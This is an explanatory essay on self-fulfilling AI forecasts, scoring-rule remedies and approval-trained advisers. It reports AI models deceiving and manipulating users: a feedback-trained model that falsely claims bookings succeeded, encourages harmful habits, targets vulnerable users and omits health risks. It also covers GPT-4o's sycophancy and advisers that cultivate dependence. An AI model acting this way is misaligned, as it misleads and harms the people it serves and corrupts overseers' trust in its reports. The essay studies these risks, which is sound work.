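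People usually train forecasters by scoring their predictions against what happened. A forecaster whose announcements change events can improve its score either by predicting an event more accurately or by making the event easier to predict. Training an adviser to be accurate therefore may not teach it to announce fixed points, which readers can rely on.

### A forecast that causes the bank run it predicts

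In a bank run, so many customers withdraw their money at once that the bank runs out of cash. Fear of a run can cause one. Suppose a newspaper announces that a certain bank will suffer a run with probability p, and that its readers' reactions make the true probability

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

The only fixed point is 0.5. Now suppose the newspaper scores its forecaster by squared error, so that the penalty is (1 − p)² if the run happens and p² if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

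f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p².

This penalty is highest at the fixed point, where it is 0.25, and lowest at p = 0 and p = 1, where it is 0.1. To see why, we can split it into two parts. The first, f(1 − f), comes from the uncertainty of the event, and even a perfectly informed forecaster would incur it. The second, (p − f)², comes from announcing something other than the true probability.

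| Announced probability | True probability afterwards | Penalty for uncertainty | Penalty for inaccuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.0025 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.0025 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Unlike a weather forecaster, the newspaper's forecaster can cut the penalty for uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.09 by announcing an extreme probability, which adds only 0.01 to the penalty for inaccuracy. The score rewards lopsided odds rather than bank runs as such, since it is the same whether the forecaster calms the depositors or panics them. Anyone who cares about the bank still has reason to worry, because one of the two best-scoring announcements nearly destroys it.

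The size of the effect depends on how strongly readers react. If the coefficient were below 0.5 instead of 0.8 and the fixed point stayed at 0.5, the honest announcement would score best, but only because the fixed point is at even odds. With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p, the reaction is half as strong and the fixed point is one third, but the best-scoring announcement is 0, which makes the true probability 0.2. In the emergency department, where people work against the forecast, the incentive to misreport nearly disappears, and the best-scoring announcement is 0.575 instead of 0.6. Announcing 0.575 raises the probability of an overflow from 0.6 to 0.6125 and improves the score by about a thousandth.

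### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, described this difference for predictive models in general. One of their examples is a bank that judges a loan applicant risky and therefore charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. Write θ for a model's settings, ℓ(Z; θ) for its loss on a piece of data Z, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises when people act on the model's predictions. A model is performatively optimal if

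θ_PO = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over Z drawn from D(θ).

It is performatively stable if

θ_PS = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over Z drawn from D(θ_PS).

A model is optimal if no other value of θ would give a better fit, counting the effect of θ on the data as well as on the predictions. It is stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produced, with those data held fixed. In the bank run example, a prediction of 0.5 is stable, and predictions of 0 and 1 are optimal.

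Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where ε expresses how strongly the prediction affects the coin. Under squared error, the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2 and X is 1, the stable model predicts 75%, which matches the true probability. The optimal model predicts 83%, but the true probability is then 77%.

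Companies commonly deal with changing data by retraining, which means fitting a new model to the outcomes that arose under the old one. In the bank example, if the forecaster first announces 0.2, runs occur in 26% of cases. It then announces 0.26, runs occur in 30.8%, and so on. The distance from 0.5 shrinks by a fifth each round, so after ten rounds the forecaster announces about 0.47. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curving upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere) and the data do not react too sensitively to the model. The last condition means that the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most a small enough constant times the distance between θ and θ′. If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. For a single announced probability under squared error, retraining converges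 if the slope of f stays between −1 and 1 by some margin.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a case with no fixed point, meaning no prediction that stays accurate once people act on it. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Patients of a certain type die 90% of the time without the extra care and 20% of the time with it. If a model predicts 90%, these patients get the care and the prediction is far too high. Retraining lowers the prediction, the care stops, and deaths rise again. The prediction with the best expected score is exactly 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger the extra care, so 90% of these patients die and the prediction is 20 percentage points too low.

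Perdomo and colleagues also showed that stable and optimal models lie close together under suitable conditions, but how close depends on how strongly people react. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) pointed out that stable models can be far from optimal and developed algorithms that aim for the optimum directly. That may be sensible for a lender who wants to minimise losses, but for a public forecaster scored on accuracy, it amounts to looking for the future that is easiest to predict. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) still aimed for stability in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, and reached stable points for a wider class of problems by including data from earlier rounds when retraining.

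### Can a better scoring rule restore honesty?

Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule. This means that a forecaster who believes an event has probability q, and who cannot affect it, gets the best expected score only by announcing q. The logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. Developers use it to train language models to predict text.

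*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proved that no strictly proper scoring rule solves the problem in general. For every such rule and every fixed point strictly between the extremes, there is some pattern of reactions under which a different announcement scores better. This holds even if the reactions are mild enough that only one fixed point exists. If reactions vary smoothly and somewhat randomly, the chance that the best-scoring announcement is such a fixed point is zero. The two can coincide only if people happen not to react to small changes in the forecast at that point, or if making the event slightly more predictable happens to bring no first-order gain, as with even odds under squared error.

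The same work gives an upper limit on how dishonest the best-scoring announcement can be. For an event with two outcomes and squared-error scoring, the announcement's error is at most the strength of people's reaction times the announcement's distance from 0.5. In the emergency department, the reaction strength is 0.5 and the announcement of 0.575 is 0.075 away from 0.5, so the limit is 0.0375. This equals the actual error, since the true probability is 0.6125. The limit is much looser for the bank run, where it allows an error of 0.4 and the actual error is 0.1. In simulations with squared-error scoring, Oesterheld and colleagues often found errors of more than 5 to 10%.

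They also showed that, for two outcomes, a rule can be designed to bring the best-scoring announcement arbitrarily close to a fixed point, provided people's reactions are bounded. For example, a rule could award e^(kp)(1 + k(1 − p)) points if the bank run happens and e^(kp)(1 − kp) if it doesn't. This rule is strictly proper for any positive k. With k = 40, the best-scoring announcement in the bank example is 0.6, and the true probability is then 0.58. With k = 400, the best-scoring announcement is 0.51. But the rule makes some errors matter far more than others. At k = 40, it penalises a small error near 0.5 almost nine million times as heavily as an equal error near 0.1, so a forecaster would learn next to nothing about fairly unlikely events. And for forecasts over three or more outcomes, which real questions often have, no rule can make the error limits arbitrarily small, according to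 Oesterheld and colleagues.

More promisingly, changing the process instead of the rule can produce fixed points, or something near them. Retraining does this when it converges. So do prediction markets, in which many people bet on an outcome, and some learning methods that take the readers' reaction as given in each round.

### When a trained predictor would respond to the incentive

The forecaster described so far is imaginary and always finds the best-scoring announcement. A trained network may never learn that its announcements change anything. If developers train it on records of past bank runs, its forecasts come after the events, so it cannot lower its penalty by causing or preventing a run, and training favours whatever fits the records.

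Selecting models by their results after deployment, by contrast, can favour outputs for their effects. Suppose a newspaper group trains a hundred forecasters on past data, gives each its own city, and after fifty banks keeps the one with the lowest average penalty. Because of a flaw in its training, one of them always announces that a run is certain. Its average penalty will be around 0.1, while a forecaster that honestly announces 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 every time, so the flawed one almost always beats it. The newspaper group has then unintentionally selected the flawed forecaster's outputs for their effects, even though nothing inside it has to represent readers or search for ways to influence them.

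Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, define three terms for such cases. An incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and experience, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance. It is pursued if the learner adopts the behaviour. A myopic algorithm, which looks only at immediate results, can keep a present incentive hidden. Failure to pursue an incentive proves little, because the learner may be too weak or badly trained. Krueger and colleagues therefore built extremely simple environments, called unit tests, where they could be confident that a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it. Hudson cites this work on the danger of population-based training, in which developers train many models side by side and choose among them by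 performance, much as the newspaper group did. The experiments predate today's language models, and they can show that a training method reveals an incentive, but not how often this happens in a commercial adviser.

Hudson lists other ways for predictors to become performative. Competition between companies can select for performative predictors even if no single developer does. A network may have learned to search for high-scoring answers. A network trained on past data may also generalise in an unwelcome way once people read its answers. Rubi and Johannes explain in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* why past data can't rule this out. The data contain no case in which the network's own prediction affected the outcome, so they fit equally well with a network that predicts the real future, including the effects of its answer, and with one that predicts a future in which it never answered.

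Sceptics reply that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which networks learn, would remove a tendency to steer long before it became competent. A network that was still bad at steering would sometimes distort its forecasts during training, lose accuracy, and get corrected. Others answer that a network able to recognise when it has readers would lose no accuracy in training, because it would distort its forecasts only afterwards. But a network that behaves well in training and prints nonsense afterwards would also escape correction, and few people expect that to arise by default. The dispute is over whether general planning ability makes networks likely to learn to steer. Training scores can't settle it, because a network that steers only after training earns the same score as one that never steers.

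The hope that a model is "just predicting" also assumes that the model is myopic, meaning that it chooses each output to be the best prediction on its own and never to make later predictions easier. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes this assumption explicit. A forecaster that looked further ahead might make a prediction that scores poorly this week if doing so made the bank more predictable next year.

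### Predicting as if nobody will read the answer

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a remedy called a counterfactual oracle, an adviser that chooses each answer as if nobody would ever read it. A random device hides a small share of the answers until the event is over, and developers train the adviser only on those. Nobody can react to a hidden answer before the event, so no choice of answer could make the event more predictable. The adviser cannot tell in advance which answers will be hidden, so it does best by answering every question as if its answer will be. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this arrangement as a causal diagram and also concludes that the adviser has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies, because what happens in the real world no longer affects its reward.

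Suppose the bank would suffer a run with probability 0.2 if there were no forecast. A counterfactual oracle announces 0.2, and the true probability rises to 0.26 once people read it. The announcement is wrong by six percentage points, but the oracle gains nothing by announcing a higher or lower number. For the emergency department, the oracle announces 0.9, the managers prepare, and the probability falls to 0.45, so the forecast is inaccurate for Friday but useful as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the general point that people who ask what might go wrong want self-defeating predictions. It also proposes a variant in which answers are hidden only inside the machine's own planning model, so users can always read them.

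The original method is slow and wasteful. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, the adviser learns nothing from the other 99, and the person whose answer is hidden goes without one. She may then ask again in different words. If the device shows her the second answer, people act on it, and the adviser influences an event that was supposed to happen without its influence.

A second oracle causes a deeper problem, which Rubi and Johannes illustrate with two companies whose oracles both forecast the price of semiconductors. Each oracle predicts as if no one will read its own answer, but takes into account that people will read the other's. In the bank example, one oracle would start from 0.2, the other would then predict 0.26, and the first would move to 0.308. The predictions settle only at 0.5, the fixed point that ignoring readers was meant to avoid. People could ask an oracle to predict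 what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist, but in that world they would probably build another. If it predicts for a world where no oracle is possible, its answers describe a world quite different from ours, and Rubi and Johannes know of no way to train an oracle to do this, since no real outcomes come from such a world.

They add that predicting an imaginary world does not by itself make an adviser harmless. Someone asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman may choose his answer to impress his friends. The method helps only to the extent that the adviser ignores the effects of its answer.

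### Paying forecasters for beating each other

People can also ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. The intensive care unit could ask how many patients would die with extra care and how many without it. Each forecast assumes a particular response, so it can't change the outcome it predicts by changing that response, though it can still affect which response people choose.

An honest predictor forecasts a 20% risk of death with care and 90% without. The hospital provides care, and the predictor's expected penalty under squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the predictor instead forecasts a risk above 90% with care, the hospital withholds it. The predictor is then scored on its true forecast of 90% without care, and the expected penalty is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A predictor trained only for accuracy therefore scores best by leading the hospital to withhold care. Hudson cites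 an older proof by Othman and Sandholm that no symmetric scoring rule for a single predictor prevents this if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so people don't have to specify how good each one is.

Hudson solves this by scoring two or more predictors against each other. Each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. The hospital judges each action by the most favourable forecast any predictor gave it. If one predictor says that 95% of patients die with care and its rival says 20%, the hospital gives the care, and the liar ends up 0.5625 points behind. If both lie, either can gain 0.5625 by switching to the truth. If a lie did get the hospital to withhold care, both predictors would give the same correct forecast of 90%, so neither would gain from the more predictable outcome. Hudson proves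 that under these rules the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no predictor can do better by changing only its own forecasts.

The main proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. The proofs guarantee honesty about the action people take, but the incentive to be honest about the other actions is weaker. One of Hudson's variants makes honesty strictly best for every action, but it requires the decision-maker to pick actions on which the forecasts differ, so even the slightest forecast error makes the choice essentially random. A hospital might also find it hard to commit to ignoring the gloomier forecast when two advisers disagree about a dangerous operation. In a toy environment, training on the competitive score improved both accuracy and decisions, and could remove manipulative behaviour a model had learned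 earlier.

The method works better for a doctor choosing between treatments than for a newspaper publishing a forecast. Thousands of depositors each react to the published forecast in their own way, and nobody can ask for a separate forecast for every combination of reactions and then choose one of those combinations.

### Training a predictor that has no stake

The most ambitious remedy is the formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which develops the Scientist AI proposal and specifies what its training may reward. The training target is a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad starting assumption about the world and a fixed dataset. The data distinguish a measured fact from a record that somebody claimed something, so that the predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating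 it.

The central requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that the objective, the updates and the choice of which saved version to release must not depend on the effects of the predictor's answers. The newspaper group's contest would break this rule. Developers may record what happened after deployment and add it to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary evidence to be explained.

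The predictor can still reason about its own influence. When asked how likely a bank run would be if the newspaper announced a probability of 0.3, it answers 0.34. A separate program, the scaffold, looks for a probability that the predictor would still give if the newspaper announced it, which is 0.5 in the bank example. A guardrail then uses the predictor to estimate how much more likely a specified harm would be if the announcement were released than if nothing were said, and withholds the announcement if the increase is too large. People can inspect the scaffold's rules, but they may not be able to see a preference inside a network.

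Bengio and colleagues use a small example to show why accuracy is not enough. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and any forecast between 25% and 75% for an upward move makes itself true. A predictor could drive the number towards 5 by forecasting mostly upward moves below 5 and mostly downward moves above it, and each forecast would be correct. They therefore define invariance as a symmetry. If the evidence so far gives no reason to distinguish two futures, swapping them must swap the predictor's answers about them and change nothing else. A predictor that pulls the number towards 5 on one side must then pull equally towards −5 on the other, so it can't bring the number to 5 from every starting point. It could still bring the number to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

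Real training never reaches the ideal posterior, so they also ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous predictor along the way. They call a predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it raises the odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount. They group predictors by their distance from the ideal, as measured by the training loss. The chance of getting a dangerous one is then at most the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If the share is one in a billion and training multiplies it by no more than a thousand, the chance is at most one in a million.

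This bound follows by simple algebra if the factor is limited, so the conclusion depends on the arguments that both numbers are small. Serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which random networks rarely make and nothing in training favours. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that, for serious harm to occur, must wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 10^−20,000. They say that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The errors may not be independent in practice, because a single false belief about which messages are harmless could produce thousands of them at once.

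The paper acknowledges that its argument doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, people who misuse the predictor, or agents built on top of it. Nor does the argument establish that the ideal posterior would recognise every hazard, or that several such predictors would be safe together. Nobody can compute either number in the bound directly, and tests could show that the share of dangerous predictors is large but could not certify that it is small. The paper gives requirements for sorting facts from claims but no finished method. It would also be hard to check from a predictor's answers whether its training met the symmetry condition.

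Two further difficulties come from outside the predictor. If customers leave advisers whose forecasts failed for those whose forecasts came true, the market selects advisers in the same way as the newspaper group's contest, even though each company trains its predictor by the rules. The scaffold can also do harm without any bad incentive. When no fixed point exists, Bengio and colleagues allow it to release the announcement with the smallest gap between forecast and result. In the intensive care unit, that announcement is 70%, which an accuracy-seeking predictor would also choose, and patients who could have been saved go without extra care. The guardrail might not block the announcement, because it compares releasing the number with releasing nothing, and those patients might not have received extra care in that case either.

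### Several forecasts that would all come true

Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* describes a start-up about to launch a machine that predicts everything from the weather to politics. An intern objects that stocks will rise or fall according to what the machine predicts. The founder insists that the machine is an impartial observer. The intern answers that several predictions could be valid, each leading to a different future, and the machine has to pick one somehow. The founder suggests picking at random, which appalls the intern because it would leave the fate of companies and nations to chance. But if the founder builds in a view of which future is best, the public will regard the machine as a manipulator, even if it is honest.

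Oesterheld and colleagues give a bank run with this property. The true probability of a run there is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct. Squared error gives no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, since the expected penalty is 0.09 for both. Its best-scoring announcement is not a fixed point at all: if the newspaper declares a run certain, one happens with probability 94.6%, and the penalty is only 0.054. Retraining avoids that announcement, but it picks a future too. A forecaster that starts anywhere below 60% ends up at 10%, and one that starts anywhere above 60% ends up at 90%. The bank's survival may then depend on which old data somebody used for the first version, which is steering with no optimiser behind it.

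Under the proposal by Bengio and colleagues, the scaffold could choose 10% because a run is harmful, as the intern did, but by a rule that anyone could read. Such a rule is easy to defend for a bank run, where almost everyone prefers the same outcome. It would be much harder to agree on a rule for forecasts about an election or housing prices, where an outcome that harms some readers benefits others.

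Even with a single fixed point, the newspaper must still choose whether to publish. In the first bank example, a run has a probability of 0.2 without a forecast, and publishing the only correct forecast raises it to 0.5. An honest newspaper might decide to print nothing. But if depositors learn that it prints nothing when a forecast would do damage, they will start to withdraw their money on days without a forecast.

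## Can an adviser rewarded by approval gain control over the person it advises?

A newspaper can score its forecaster by checking whether the bank run happened. Most advice can't be checked this way. A hospital manager who follows one plan never finds out how the others would have gone. Companies that sell language models therefore also train them on whether people like the answers, which is easier to find out. This training risks encouraging flattery. It could also favour answers that make people depend on the adviser, because people who depend on an adviser may rate it more highly.

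### How approval selects answers

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

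Rewarding an adviser for approval selects outputs for their effect on people, even if that effect is only momentary approval. The search for these outputs happens during training, so the finished model can flatter the manager without predicting how she will react.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this search makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to affirm what a user believes even when the belief is false or unwise. In an idealised version of the training, the model ends up giving answer y with a probability proportional to

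(its probability before this training) × exp(β × the reward for y),

where β expresses how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

Suppose the manager writes that her queue is long because the receptionists are lazy, which is false. Before this training, the model would agree with her 20% of the time. The raters who compare answers mildly prefer agreement, choosing it over a correction in 60% of cases. In the standard type of reward model, agreement then earns log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more reward than a correction, so each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The raters' mild preference can therefore become a strong one in the model: it agrees with her 65% of the time at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10.

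In general, agreement increases if the agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(β × reward) than the corrections. When training is hard (large β), a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can be enough to increase agreement, even if corrections score better on average. A model that almost never agreed with the error before training changes little.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took quiz questions and added remarks such as a user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring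 one. As the number of candidates grew, the selected answer endorsed the mistake more often on questions where the reward models scored agreement higher, and less often on the rest.

Approval therefore favoured the correct answer on most of these questions. But raters can look up the answer to a quiz question. If a manager asks whether "shorter waiting times" is a good target, raters have much less to check an agreeable reply against, so the bias towards agreement may well be larger for advice. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question rates the answer, because people tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. They have not tested this, but users who press a thumbs-up button are rating answers to their own questions.

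One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the raters' preference for agreement and keep the rate of agreement at 20%. The method requires someone to know that the belief is false and a program that reliably detects endorsements of it. A model trained against a faulty detector may learn forms of agreement that the detector misses.

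### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

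The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, published a week after the release, and it does not establish how much each change contributed.

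Users' approval also affected the decision to release the new version. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good, though none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had therefore used approval to select twice, first among answers during training and then among versions of the model, and a perfect reward model would not have prevented the second selection.

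In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A New York Times investigation later that year, for which the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, suggests that longer-term measures can make matters worse. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but lost the argument when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder adds that the share of users who returned each day and each week had reportedly become a key measure of success.

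Some users had become strongly attached to ChatGPT before the April update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the investigation, describes emails the company's leaders received in March from people who felt that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases are alarming, but we can't tell from them how many of the crises would have happened anyway, or how many were due to training on approval.

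### A model that learned whom to mislead

Experiments can isolate the effect of training on approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the model on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Nobody asked the model to manipulate anyone, and the only new behaviour available to reward came from random variation in its replies.

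The conversations started from about 128,000 different situations of four kinds. In one kind, users of a therapy chatbot wanted support for harmful habits such as gambling or theft, and the model learned to encourage these habits. In another, a ticket-booking tool always failed and users gave poor ratings when told about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with users, including those with extreme views.

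The fourth kind bears most directly on whether advice can steer outcomes. Users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and were more satisfied with the rest of the conversation if they went ahead. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Its reward depended partly on what people did after reading the advice, so training selected the advice for its effect on their actions. The researchers admit it is unrealistic for a harmful choice to reliably put people in a good mood. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, and did not try to estimate how common it is.

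In the therapy conversations, the model learned to give harmful replies even when only 2% of users rewarded them. It learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave everybody else appropriate advice. In a variant, the two groups' descriptions differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to mislead the users who liked red. In another, the two groups' opening messages were identical, so the model could tell the users apart only from what they wrote later. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with the vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. A rare group can influence training this much because a model that can recognise its members can treat them differently without losing reward from the majority.

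Two remedies helped less than Williams and colleagues expected. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, up to three quarters of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on standard safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training reduced the damage in some settings. In the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about the tickets but learned to talk people out of wanting them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after the original training, and they showed none when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

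When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. The experiment therefore shows that training selected replies for their effects, but leaves open whether the trained model compares how possible replies would affect the person it is talking to.

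The users in these experiments were programs, and the models were small by today's standards (the largest had 27 billion parameters). Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study which found that RLHF can lead models to mislead human raters about factual and programming questions. In their own experiments, all the manipulation was rewarded within one or two replies. They tried training over up to ten steps, but this was unstable and didn't produce significantly more harmful behaviour. The results therefore provide little evidence about an adviser that gives up some approval today to make people more dependent on it next month.

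### Reliance as an investment

Oberman models this slower process mathematically. He gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking. A year later she still wants to go to the same places, but she follows every turn and can't work out the route alone.

Let ε_t be her reliance in round t, meaning the share of her behaviour that follows the adviser's message m_t. Her situation x_t then changes according to

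x_{t+1} ~ (1 − ε_t) T_0(x_t) + ε_t D(x_t, m_t).

With probability 1 − ε_t she does what she would have done anyway, which leads to the outcomes described by T_0. With probability ε_t she does as the message directs, which leads to the outcomes described by D. Reliance itself changes according to

ε_{t+1} = (1 − δ) ε_t + η(m_t)(1 − ε_t).

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η(m_t) is how strongly a message builds it. The factor 1 − ε_t makes the same message add less the more she already relies on the adviser. If every message has η = 0.01 and nothing fades, reliance grows from 0 to 14% after 15 messages and 63% after 100. If reliance also fades at a rate of 0.01, it levels off at 50%.

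In each round, the adviser either answers as helpfully as it can, which leaves η at 0, or cultivates reliance with a message that is more engaging or flattering but slightly less useful. Its reward is the person's approval, which a cultivating message reduces by c in that round. A further assumption is that people who rely on an adviser question its answers less and therefore rate the same answer higher, which adds αε_t to the adviser's reward in every round.

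This makes cultivation an investment. One cultivating message, sent when reliance is zero, raises reliance by η and therefore brings in αη in the next round, and a little less in each later round if reliance fades. The adviser discounts the future by a factor γ per round, so with γ = 0.95 it values approval in the next round at 95% of approval now. Over an endless relationship, the message brings in αηγ/(1 − γ(1 − δ)). This exceeds the cost c only if γ is greater than

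γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

Take Oberman's numbers, α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0. The threshold is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. An adviser with γ = 0.9 would gain 0.09 from a cultivating message that costs 0.1, so it answers honestly for ever. With γ = 0.95 it would gain 0.19, so it cultivates. Each further message gains less, because there is less reliance left to build, and the adviser stops when reliance reaches

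1 − c(1 − γ)/(αηγ),

which is about 47% here. That takes 64 messages. With γ = 0.99 it stops at about 90%. If reliance fades, the adviser may never stop. In one of the cases Oberman computed, it goes on cultivating for ever to keep reliance at two thirds.

The length of the relationship matters as well as patience. Suppose reliance resets to zero after a fixed number of rounds. With γ = 0.95, a cultivating message at the start of a 15-round session gains 0.097, slightly less than it loses. In a 16-round session it gains 0.102, so the best policy switches from never cultivating to cultivating. The same calculation for longer sessions gives the following results.

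| Rounds in a session | Cultivating messages | Reliance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 12 | 11% |
| 60 | 34 | 29% |
| No limit | 64 | 47% |

The switch between 15 and 16 rounds is sharp but has little immediate effect. A manager who had a sixteenth round with this adviser would end the session with a reliance of 1%. The danger comes from sessions several times longer.

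Oberman measures the damage by what people can still guarantee themselves, whatever the adviser says. In his smallest example, a person chooses each round between a difficult task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Without advice, she would always choose the difficult one. If the adviser recommends the easy one, she averages 1 − ε per round, where ε is her reliance on the adviser, so at a reliance of 47% she can count on only 0.53. If the adviser recommends the difficult task every time, she gets the full 1, but her guarantee is still 0.53 because the adviser could change its recommendation.

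Whether she has lost anything in that case depends on one's values. In the theory of Aghion and Tirole, a boss with a good adviser checks less and is better off by her own standard. Oberman follows a tradition in political philosophy in which people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does. His overall index of disempowerment allows for both views. It sums two losses, the value already lost because the world has changed and the loss of guaranteed value from where the person is now, then subtracts a credit for an adviser that actually helps. For the kind adviser, the credit cancels the loss and the index is zero.

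### A check, a cap and a reset

Suppose an inspector tests the adviser before its release and certifies that people hardly follow it. With γ = 0.95, reliance can still reach 47%, and with a sufficiently patient adviser it can approach 100%. The initial level of reliance alone sets no limit on later losses, so the certificate can't rule out a large loss. This is because the conversation changes how much people rely on the adviser, though Oberman stresses that the loss is not necessarily large in every deployment.

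A rule that no message may shift behaviour by more than the current level of reliance doesn't help either. Every message satisfies it automatically, because a message affects only the share of behaviour that follows advice. A stricter limit on each message can also miss cultivation. The adviser could recommend what the manager was already going to do and praise her judgement. Her decision that day would be the same, but she might check its advice less the next time.

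If an outside rule keeps reliance ε below a cap ε̄ at all times, and each round is worth at most 1, the person's guaranteed total falls by at most ε̄/(1 − γ)². This limit can be too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.95, the most anyone could lose is 20, and a 5% cap also gives a limit of 20. The general formula is therefore informative only for caps below 5%, although in the two-task example the loss at 5% would be only 1. A cap also leaves the adviser with a reason to cultivate reliance until it reaches the cap, unless the cap is so low that even one cultivating message would exceed it.

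Resetting reliance to its starting level at regular intervals removes an approval-maximising adviser's incentive to build it, if the intervals are too short for building reliance to increase the adviser's total approval. But a reset does not limit how much reliance can build up within an interval. If each message could close 20% of the remaining gap to full reliance, 14 messages would raise reliance from zero to 96%. A reset also does little for someone who trusts the adviser completely from the start.

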